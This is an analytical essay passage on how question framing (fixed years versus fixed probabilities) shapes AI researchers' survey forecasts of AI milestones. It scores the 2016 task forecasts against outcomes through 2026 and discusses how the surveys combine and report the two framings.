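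Anchoring on the present, combined with a pull toward the middle of the probability scale, fits the most results. For distant milestones, anchoring makes the fixed-probabilities dates too early, so the fixed-years curve looks late by comparison. For nearer tasks, the pull toward the middle lowers the fixed-years answers at dates where the fixed-probabilities group is at 90%, and anchoring widens the gap further. At the 50% mark, the pull has no effect of its own, and anchoring causes an error of only a few years.

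Rounding could easily hide an error of that size. A researcher whose real 50% date for some task is 12 years away might start from the present, stop at 9 years and round to 10. If asked for the chance within 10 years, the same researcher might think it is a little over 40% and round to 50%. The two answers would match, although the real 50% date is two years later.

The combination only works if the pull toward the middle is weak when people feel sure of their answer. Respondents who gave AI researchers a 0% chance of being automated within 10 years, or gave AI a 99% chance of folding laundry within 50 years, were evidently not starting from even odds. People plausibly start from even odds only when nothing better comes to mind, but no survey has tested this extra assumption.

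It is harder to explain why anchoring on the present would affect some milestones and not others. Differences in uncertainty don't seem to be the reason, though anchoring might be stronger where people are less certain, because they can stop counting at the first date that seems plausible. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities half, the 90% date was four times as far away as the 10% date for both truck drivers and AI researchers, so respondents were equally uncertain about both jobs relative to the distance. Yet the fixed-years half put the 10% date for AI researchers twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities half did, while the two halves gave matching 50% dates for truck drivers.

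Overprecision could explain the flatter fixed-years curves without a pull toward even odds. People who supply values are usually overprecise. If the fixed-probabilities group is too, its curve is too steep, and an undistorted fixed-years curve would look flat beside it. Medians from two separate groups can't show which curve is distorted, so both explanations fit the near-term tasks equally well. Either explanation needs the list of years to account for the 2019 reversals.

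The assumption that the event will happen and misreadings of the question probably contribute less. At the generous limits worked out above, the two together would account for nearly all of the HLMI gap at year 20. But that would require every missing answer to come from a skeptic and every misread answer to come from an optimist, and it would still leave some of the gap at year 10 unexplained.

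## Which framing predicts better

In the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other". A reader could trust the fixed-years answers, trust the fixed-probabilities answers, or decide that answers so sensitive to wording deserve little trust. For years, people had only general arguments to go on. But the nearest year in the 2016 questions was ten years away, and that period ended in mid-2026, so some of the forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

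### Arguments for each framing, and for neither

The case for fixed years rests mostly on laboratory studies, in which people who judge values chosen by someone else are usually better calibrated than people who supply the values themselves. Fixed-years respondents can also express the belief that an event may never happen by giving low probabilities. But the laboratory results concern the width of distributions, and a framing could produce distributions of the right width that are all twenty years too late.

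The usual argument for fixed probabilities is that they make new surveys comparable with older ones. AI Impacts called this framing "the way it has been asked before", and it goes back to the oldest poll in the series. According to Müller and Bostrom, Donald Michie's poll in the early 1970s asked for the number of years before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Not every older poll did this, however. Attendees at the AI@50 conference in 2006 chose from periods such as "within 10 years" and "between 11 and 25 years". Comparability helps measure changes in opinion, even if the answers are consistently biased, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

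A better argument for fixed-probabilities questions is that they don't suggest any years, whereas the years listed in the 2019 survey seem to have influenced the answers. People answering fixed-probabilities questions also see a list, but it is always 10%, 50% and 90%, and those numbers seem unlikely to suggest one decade over another.

The third position is that neither set of answers is worth much. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues count framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change in wording changes the answers a lot, even the aggregate answer to any one version is a poor guide. They mention an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

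Adamczewski's suggestion that expert opinion might be "undefined or unstable" goes a step further. If it is right, there may be no settled forecast for either framing to distort, and asking which framing reveals the researchers' real beliefs would be a mistake. (Adamczewski himself calls this a "rather philosophical point".)

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), explains that most people have no worked-out answer to most questions, so they come up with one on the spot and the wording influences it. His example is a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. Wording could sway only people without firm views, and many AI researchers may have none about human-level AI, since their work might be on computer vision or robot arms. The 2023 survey supports this, because only 7.6% of respondents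 said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

People who invent a date might choose one that sounds reasonable. Alexander cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly reports that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the dataset is small. Alexander also found that the dates researchers gave for the 32 narrow tasks moved later by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022. If researchers had always put the tasks the same number of years away, the dates would have moved six years.

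The two halves of the 2016 sample largely agreed about which tasks were hardest, so their answers can't be pure invention. The fixed-probabilities half gave its latest 50% dates to four tasks: proving publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics contest, writing bestselling fiction and translating a newly discovered language. The fixed-years half rated all four among the six tasks least likely to be achieved within 10 years. Only outcomes can show whether this agreement reflects knowledge of what will be difficult for AI or just a shared impression of what sounds difficult.

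### The scorings of 2023

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, seems to have been the first person to score the task forecasts. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) used only the fixed-probabilities medians, because the first year asked about in the other framing was still three years away.

Levermore assessed the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, so he took the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether AI had publicly done each task a year later. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

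Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore's post originally gave 0.19, but he changed it two days later after reconsidering two tasks, StarCraft and explaining a game-playing AI's moves. The second task accounts for the whole difference, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

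Levermore then tested what would have happened if the researchers had given different dates:

- Making every date 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ).
- Making every date 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29.
- Randomly swapping the forecasts among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order in which tasks would fall. He tried only one random arrangement, though.

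The first of these results is only weak evidence against fixed years. That framing usually gives later dates, but it doesn't multiply every date by 1.5. For many tasks it leaves the 50% date unchanged and delays the 90% date, and for a few it gives earlier forecasts. Levermore's method also exaggerates the effect of small shifts for some tasks, because he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question. A task with a 50% date of 5 years counts as a 50% forecast, but if the date moves to 6 years, the forecast drops to 10%.

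Alexander graded the same fixed-probabilities forecasts and reached the same verdict on every task except the history essay, which he counted as achieved. He found that the researchers' forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. This accuracy astonished him at first, but he changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks. By his grading, nine of them happened earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none happened on time or later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of the task being achieved so soon.

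AI had already achieved some of the nine tasks by the time of the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 predicted that AI wouldn't be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey, achieved five more tasks that respondents had put four to ten years away. Alexander concludes that the 2016 respondents were mostly lucky. Respondents in both surveys predicted that medium-hard tasks would take five to ten years, which happened to be about right in 2016.

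This is good evidence against trusting fixed-probabilities dates too far, but it isn't evidence that fixed years predict better, because neither Levermore nor Alexander scored the fixed-years answers. No later scoring seems to compare the two framings. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, for example, covers scores on AI benchmarks and doesn't compare ways of asking.

### Scoring the ten-year answers

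The medians that AI Impacts published are enough to make the comparison. For the fixed-years half, the median answer for year 10 is already a probability. For the other half, a straight line between the two nearest answers gives one. The high-school history essay is a good example. The fixed-probabilities half gave it a 50% chance by year 7 and a 90% chance by year 15, so the chance for year 10 is

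$$50\% + 40\% \times \frac{10-7}{15-7} = 65\%$$

The fixed-years half gave 25%. If AI could write such an essay by mid-2026, the two halves' Brier scores are

$$(1-0.25)^2 = 0.56 \qquad (1-0.65)^2 = 0.12$$

and the fixed-probabilities half did much better.

The essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore counted this milestone as unmet in February 2023, and when a commenter asked a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay, she gave it 5 out of 9. After GPT-4 came out the next month, Levermore wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the criteria, though he hadn't looked into it in depth. Alexander agreed that AI reached the milestone in 2023.

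The Putnam task was to do as well as the best human entrants in the contest, a six-hour exam for undergraduates. In December 2025, an official proctor gave the company Axiom the problems as each part of the exam began, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Its system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time. It solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Each problem is worth ten points, so AxiomProver could have earned at most 80 under strict exam conditions, compared with a top human score of 110 in MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. But the question was whether a top lab could do it within a year. Since AxiomProver needed only a few extra days in December 2025, the answer for mid-2026 is safely yes.

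The clearest physical task is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the humanoid robot that won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026 ran faster than the human world record. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives its time as 50:26, against 57:20 for the human record, and says it ran without remote control. At that pace, the robot would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, and no human has run the distance in under 12 and a half.

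The table adds five tasks that both Levermore and Alexander had already counted as achieved in 2023. If a task's 90% date fell before year 10, its fixed-probabilities forecast counts as 90%. The Putnam's 10% date came after year 10, so the table uses a straight line from zero to that date, which gives 7% at year 10.

| Task | Achieved | Chance by year 10: fixed years | Chance by year 10: fixed probabilities | Brier score: fixed years | Brier score: fixed probabilities |
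|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | 2019 | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Writing simple Python code | 2021 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Transcribing speech | 2022 | 65% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Answering factual questions | 2022 | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Explaining moves in a game | 2022 | 30% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Writing a history essay | 2023 | 25% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 2025 | 5% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
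| Running 5 kilometers | 2026 | 30% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Levermore and Alexander also agreed on five other tasks. Across all 13 tasks, the average score is 0.35 for the fixed-years half and 0.21 for the fixed-probabilities half. The fixed-probabilities half gave the higher chance for nine tasks, the halves tied on three, and the fixed-years half did better only on transcribing speech.

Other tasks are harder to judge. The theorem task required AI to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. AI can clearly do the proving. For instance, wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved four previously open problems in early 2026. But somebody had already posed those problems, so such results don't show that a lab could have built a system that routinely comes up with its own theorems.

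Two physical tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, are also uncertain. Alexander and Levermore both counted them as unmet in 2023, and neither task has had a public result as decisive as the Beijing race. It is safer to calculate the scores twice, with the three uncertain tasks counted as met and then as unmet.

| Task | Chance by year 10: fixed years, fixed probabilities | Brier scores if feasible by mid-2026 | Brier scores if not |
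|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 5%, 10% | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.003, 0.01 |
| Folding laundry | 55%, 90% | 0.20, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.81 |
| Assembling LEGO | 57.5%, 50% | 0.18, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.25 |

For each of these tasks, the better framing depends entirely on the verdict.

### Why achieved tasks favor the earlier forecast

The same is true of any single forecast. If one framing gives a task probability $p$ and the other gives it a lower probability $q$, the higher forecast always scores better when the task is achieved, because $(1-p)^2 < (1-q)^2$, and the lower one always scores better when it isn't, because $p^2 > q^2$. Scores on a set of only achieved tasks therefore show only which framing gave higher probabilities. Someone who answered 100% for everything would have gotten a perfect score of zero on the 13 tasks.

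A fair test needs tasks that failed as well as tasks that succeeded. If tasks of some kind really have a chance $\pi$ of being achieved, the higher forecast has the better score on average when

$$\pi > \frac{p+q}{2}$$

For laundry, the midpoint is 72.5%. The evidence would favor the fixed-probabilities framing only if AI achieved about three quarters of the tasks with forecasts like these, and the result for one task can't show whether it does.

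The format itself may have little to do with which framing predicts better, as the 2019 survey shows. For writing simple Python code, the fixed-years half gave a 40% chance within five years, and the fixed-probabilities half gave 10%. AI could write such code by 2021, so fixed years scores 0.36 and fixed probabilities 0.81 (lower is better). The two framings had tied on this task in 2016, and fixed years did better in 2019 because it gave the earlier forecast that time.

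Levermore's verdicts allow a fairer test because they cover all 32 tasks from 2016, including the 22 he judged unmet. Drawing a straight line from zero to the median for year 10 gives a fixed-years forecast for five and a half years. The fixed-probabilities answers score 0.22 when they are interpolated in the same way instead of rounded down. The fixed-years answers score 0.20, whether we assume a straight line or a constant yearly chance.

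On the full set of tasks, the fixed-years framing does slightly better, but the difference means very little. With straight lines, most of it comes from Angry Birds, where the fixed-probabilities half was more confident about something that didn't happen. If the history essay counts as achieved by then, as in Alexander's grading, both halves score 0.22.

The ten-year scores for the full set depend on the 19 tasks outside the group of 13. If none of them had become feasible by mid-2026, the fixed-years half would score better, with 0.26 against 0.31 for the fixed-probabilities half. If all of them had, the fixed-probabilities half would score much better, with 0.24 against 0.40. The real result is between these extremes, and someone would have to judge each task carefully to find it.

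The most useful tasks for comparing the two framings would be the nine that the fixed-probabilities half gave at least a 90% chance of being feasible by year 10. If that half was well calibrated, AI should be able to do at least eight of them by then. The fixed-years half gave them an average chance of 57%, which implies about five. By 2023, AI had done four (poker, factual questions, sorting lists and grouping images of unfamiliar objects). The other five are phone banking, laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The fixed-years forecasts were closer if only one of these five was feasible by mid-2026, and the fixed-probabilities forecasts were closer if four or five were.

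Public results can't fully settle which framing predicts better because, as Levermore points out, a task may be feasible even if no lab has bothered with it. Angry Birds may well be an example, since beating people at it would bring a top lab little money or prestige. Counting such tasks as failures unfairly favors whichever framing gave the lower probabilities.

### How much nine tasks, or 32, can show

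Even a complete set of verdicts would contain less information than its size suggests, because one breakthrough can achieve many tasks at once. Progress in language models was behind the essay and most of the question-answering tasks, and Alexander counted five tasks that fell to ChatGPT alone. If the outcomes of $n$ tasks have an average correlation of $r$, they carry about as much information as

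$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), 32 tasks are worth about three. Had language models stalled in 2018, the fixed-years half would probably have looked much wiser, with exactly the same answers. The small groups behind the medians add further noise.

A framing that predicts the tasks well may not predict HLMI well, either. Levermore warns that accuracy on near-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on long-term ones, though he found no evidence for or against this. The framing effect also takes a different form for many near tasks than for HLMI, which is another reason for doubt. A framing could predict a task five years away accurately and still put HLMI decades too early or too late, particularly if people anchor on the present and the error grows with distance.

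The 2016 forecasts for HLMI itself can also be scored at year 10. Respondents asked about fixed years gave it a 1% chance by then. Those asked about fixed probabilities gave it a 10% chance within 15 years, which implies about 7% within 10. Machines can't yet do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the fixed-years forecast was closer, with a squared error of 0.0001 compared with 0.004. This is very weak evidence for that framing, since both groups thought HLMI was very unlikely by 2026.

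The halves disagreed more in 2023, when the fixed-years half gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and the fixed-probabilities half's answers implied 23%. If HLMI has arrived by late 2033, the fixed-probabilities half will score better; otherwise, the fixed-years half will. But one outcome can't show which forecast was more reasonable.

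## How surveys combine the two framings, and what they could do instead

Nobody yet knows which framing predicts better, so the ESPAI team averages them. The widely quoted 2023 forecast is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years after the survey. The fixed-probabilities half alone would have given 2040 (17 years), and the fixed-years half 2057 (34 years).

### How 17 and 34 years become 24

Once Grace and colleagues have fitted each person's curve, it no longer matters which framing the answers came from, and they can average all the curves together. With 875 people in the fixed-probabilities half and 837 in the fixed-years half, the combined forecast is

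$$F_{\text{combined}}(t) = \frac{875\,F_{\text{probs}}(t) + 837\,F_{\text{years}}(t)}{1712}$$

where $F_{\text{probs}}$ and $F_{\text{years}}$ are the average curves of the two halves. This reaches 50% at year 24. A straight line between the fixed-years half's mean answers for years 20 and 40 puts that half at about 39% in year 24, so the other half must be at about 61%. Neither half, in other words, gives even odds for the headline date.

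The headline year also depends on how many people get each version. It would have been about 2052 if three quarters of respondents had received the fixed-years questions, and about 2043 if three quarters had received the other version (both are straight-line estimates). An even split is the natural choice for measuring the framing effect, but it isn't necessarily the right weighting for a forecast.

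At low probabilities, the combined forecast is earlier than the median answer in either half of the survey. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey, while the median answers reach 10% after 10 years in the fixed-years half and after 5 years in the other. An average of probabilities can be raised by a minority who expect HLMI very soon. In the fixed-years half, for example, the mean chance for year 10 was 18%, while the median was 10%.

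### Why average, and what the average hides

AI Impacts presents the use of several framings as a way to mitigate the inconsistency of experts' answers. There is also a mathematical argument for averaging. Suppose the halves give probabilities $a$ and $b$ for some year, and the outcome $x$ is 1 if HLMI has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. Then

$$\frac{(a-x)^2+(b-x)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{a+b}{2}-x\right)^2 = \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

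The right-hand side can't be negative, so whatever happens, the averaged forecast's Brier score is at least as good as the mean of the two halves' scores. That is a good reason to average when you don't know which half to trust. But the guaranteed gain is small (about 0.01 at year 24), and averaging doesn't help much if both halves are wrong in the same direction.

The main cost is that the published chart looks more certain than it should. The combined curve has a 95% confidence band around it, which Adamczewski explains is a bootstrap interval. It shows how much the average would vary if the team had happened to sample different researchers, with the same mix of questions. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and with 1,712 people the band can extend at most about

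$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1712}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

on either side. At year 24, the two halves are about 11 points above and below the combined curve, far outside the band. A larger sample would make the band narrower still without bringing the halves any closer together.

Readers who see only the headline figure don't see any of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, calls 2047 the survey's "median estimate", though it is the year when an averaged probability curve reaches 50%. The paper's example of a framing effect is the 69-year difference between HLMI and FAOL.

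### Beyond the last named year

Fixed-years respondents give no probabilities beyond year 40 or 50, so the fitted shape determines the rest of their curves. This matters little for the headline HLMI forecast, which is 24 years after the survey, but a lot for FAOL. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, which is 93 years after the survey and 43 years after the last date any fixed-years respondent considered.

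Suppose someone gives the median answers for FAOL from that half, which are 0%, 2% and 10% by years 10, 20 and 50. If the yearly chance after year 50 stays at its average for years 20 to 50, this person's 50% date is about 257 years away. If the chance keeps growing as before along a Weibull curve (a common alternative to the gamma), the date is about 142 years away. Both curves fit the three answers, allowing for rounding.

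The fitted curve can also miss the answers people gave. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the team's fitting method tends to match two and miss the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

Surprisingly, this hardly affects the combined forecast. Adamczewski tried other families of curves, including some that pass exactly through all three points, and none changed the average dramatically. This gives more reason to trust the headline HLMI forecast than the forecasts for distant dates, where any curve is a guess at what people would have said about years they weren't asked about. For example, the published method gives an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843, but that date isn't a finding about researchers' opinions.

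### Comparing surveys fairly

A poll that used one framing is best compared with answers to the same framing in other surveys. Müller and Bostrom's poll asked for years, so its 2023 counterpart is 2040, rather than the combined forecast of 2047. Combined forecasts can be compared with each other as long as the surveys use the same mix of framings and ask about the same years.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between their 50% date of 2060 and the 2058 they quote for 2016, and they describe forecasts as stable. Both dates combine the two framings, but AI Impacts points out that the 2019 team changed many of the questions. The 2019 definition of human-level AI was easier to meet, which could have offset a real change in opinion.

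Even within the ESPAI, the evidence for a change of opinion between 2022 and 2023 comes mostly from one framing, because Grace and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities answers to test for it. For instance, the 50% date for FAOL moved 37.5 years earlier on their trimmed average (95% range 13 to 62 years), whereas the combined forecast moved 48 years earlier.

The restriction makes sense for a test of 50% dates, because fixed-years respondents never give them. But those respondents faced the same horizons in both editions, so the team could have compared their probabilities directly. That comparison would be worth doing because the people recontacted in 2019 changed their forecasts under one framing but not the other.

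AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for a future edition. The code can reproduce the old method but also offers his preferred one. On the 2023 data, his recommended settings give a 50% date of 2073, because they merge HLMI with FAOL and take medians instead of means. If AI Impacts adopted those settings, it would have to recalculate the older forecasts as well, or the headline date would shift by 26 years even if researchers' views had not changed.

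### One headline or two

Adamczewski argues for merging the results mainly because of how people use them. He says one number will spread whatever the researchers do, and that publishing several lets readers choose whichever suits their preconceptions. To check, he looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

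He would replace the confidence band with a shaded area containing the middle half of respondents' curves. For his merged forecast, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, and the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. He is very confident that showing this range is an improvement, but only moderately confident about merging HLMI with FAOL. (A band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.)

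The range corrects the false impression of agreement, but it mixes disagreement between researchers with variation that exists only because half of them answered a different question. A reader looking at the shaded area can't tell how much comes from each.

The opposing view is that results that depend this much on how the question is framed shouldn't be merged at all. Adamczewski replies that separate results should be available, but that science always involves combining things that differ in some respects. He adds that the ESPAI team is inconsistent, since it merges fixed-year and fixed-probability answers but keeps HLMI and FAOL apart.

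That inconsistency seems defensible. Respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, whereas the two framings ask about exactly the same event, so the case for merging the framings is stronger. But that doesn't justify leaving the separate dates to an appendix, where Grace and colleagues plot them for HLMI. "2047 (2040 when asked for a year, 2057 when asked for a probability)" is short enough for an abstract and includes the figure people need to compare the result with other polls.

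Reporting results for both framings is also practical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, lists them in separate rows of a table, with medians, quartiles and confidence intervals for each.

### Other ways to ask

Better reporting leaves the discrepancy in place. Changing the questions might reduce it, though the evidence for each alternative is indirect.

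A survey could ask each person for both years and probabilities, point out any conflict between the answers, and let the person revise them. The ESPAI team doesn't mix framings, to avoid confusing people, and the questionnaire already takes a median of about 16 minutes. But asking only the HLMI question both ways would add little time. If the team randomized which version came first, each person's first answers would also continue the existing series.

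Asking forecasters the question in both framings isn't enough if nobody points out when their answers conflict. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people spent four months forecasting existential risks. In a survey afterwards, about 26% of the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least a 50% chance by 2070. Yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

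There is some evidence that adjusting answers helps. In experiments by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, calibration improved when people judged a range repeatedly until it had the desired probability. It is an open question whether researchers' timelines would settle in the same way. If people ended up with similar dates whichever version they saw first, that would suggest they had an underlying belief that the single questions distorted. If their final answers stayed close to their first ones, Adamczewski's "undefined or unstable" would look like the better description.

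**Showing the curve.** ESPAI respondents never see the curve that analysts fit to their answers. A survey could draw it immediately. Someone who answered 5, 20 and 50 years would see that this implies roughly a 23% chance by year 10, and could object. The respondent whose 90% became 99.98% would presumably have objected. Seeing the later part of the curve would particularly help fixed-years respondents, who could correct the extrapolation themselves. No ESPAI edition has tried this, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

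Surveys could use Haran, Moore and Morewedge's method, which reduced overprecision in their experiments, and ask people to divide 100% among periods that cover the whole future. For HLMI, these might be the next 10 years, years 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, anything later, and never. Adding the probabilities period by period gives a cumulative curve that can't fall. Some people now misread the fixed-years question as asking about separate periods, and here that reading would be correct. Skeptics could also assign probability to "never".

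The drawback is that the choice of boxes can influence the forecast. A respondent with no opinion who spread their probability evenly over those six boxes would reach 50% at year 40. If the designers split the first decade into two boxes, the same respondent would reach 50% at about year 30. Probably nobody would answer that passively, but many AI researchers have thought little about timelines, and a shift even half that large would matter. The designers could measure the effect by randomly assigning respondents to different sets of boxes.

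The easiest change is to tell respondents that the probabilities are cumulative. The question could ask for the chance that HLMI will exist "by the end of 2043, including any earlier date", and the survey software could ask respondents to check probabilities that fall over time, so that the team wouldn't have to delete those answers afterwards. Clearer wording should shrink the part of the gap due to misreading, though not the gap at year 10. The team could give the new wording to a random half of the fixed-years group to keep the results comparable.

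### Which formats other forecasts use

Most current forecasting exercises don't combine the framings the way the ESPAI does. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, the format varies by question. One fixed-years question was about the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040.

For some events, LEAP instead reports dates for fixed probabilities. In late 2025, the panel predicted when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Readers who compare LEAP's answers across questions therefore have to check the format of each one.

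The 2022 tournament used both formats, but for different events. Forecasters gave dates for an "advanced AI" that could pass four specific tests, including a two-hour Turing test. They gave probabilities for the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A straight line between the superforecasters' median probabilities reaches 50% in about 2077, while their median date for advanced AI was 2060. For experts, the corresponding years are about 2056 and 2046. Forecasts were again later when the question named the year, but Hadshar thinks the difference suggests that forecasters consider advanced AI the lower bar. The data can't distinguish that explanation from a framing effect.

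The forecasting website Metaculus asks for the date of the first general AI system without using either ESPAI framing. People shape a whole probability distribution over dates on the screen, so they see the curve they are submitting. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a conventional fixed-probabilities question, giving the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

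| Forecast | Event | Format | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | Both, combined | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023, one half | HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2023, other half | HLMI | Fixed years | 2057 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | Fixed probabilities | 2060 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | Fixed years | About 2077 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | General AI system | Whole distribution | 2039 |
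| Metaculus, 2025 | General AI system | Whole distribution | 2031 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Over 90% of roles automatable | Fixed probabilities | 2033 |

The safety leaders' median of 2033 is 14 years earlier than the ESPAI headline, but only 7 years earlier than the median for the half of ESPAI respondents who answered in the same format. Matching the formats therefore removes half of the apparent disagreement between safety leaders and AI researchers. The remaining 7 years could easily come from the two and a half years of AI progress between the surveys, or from the safety leaders being people who already worried about AI.

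Questions with the same format can still ask about different events. The safety leaders' question was about jobs, so it resembles FAOL more than HLMI, and the median FAOL date in the fixed-probabilities half was 2093. But their threshold of 90% is much easier to reach than FAOL's requirement of every occupation. For Metaculus, it isn't clear which half of the ESPAI is the right comparison. Its 2023 median of 2039 is close to the fixed-probabilities date of 2040, but Metaculus forecasters adjust a visible curve, so they can think about years and probabilities at once.
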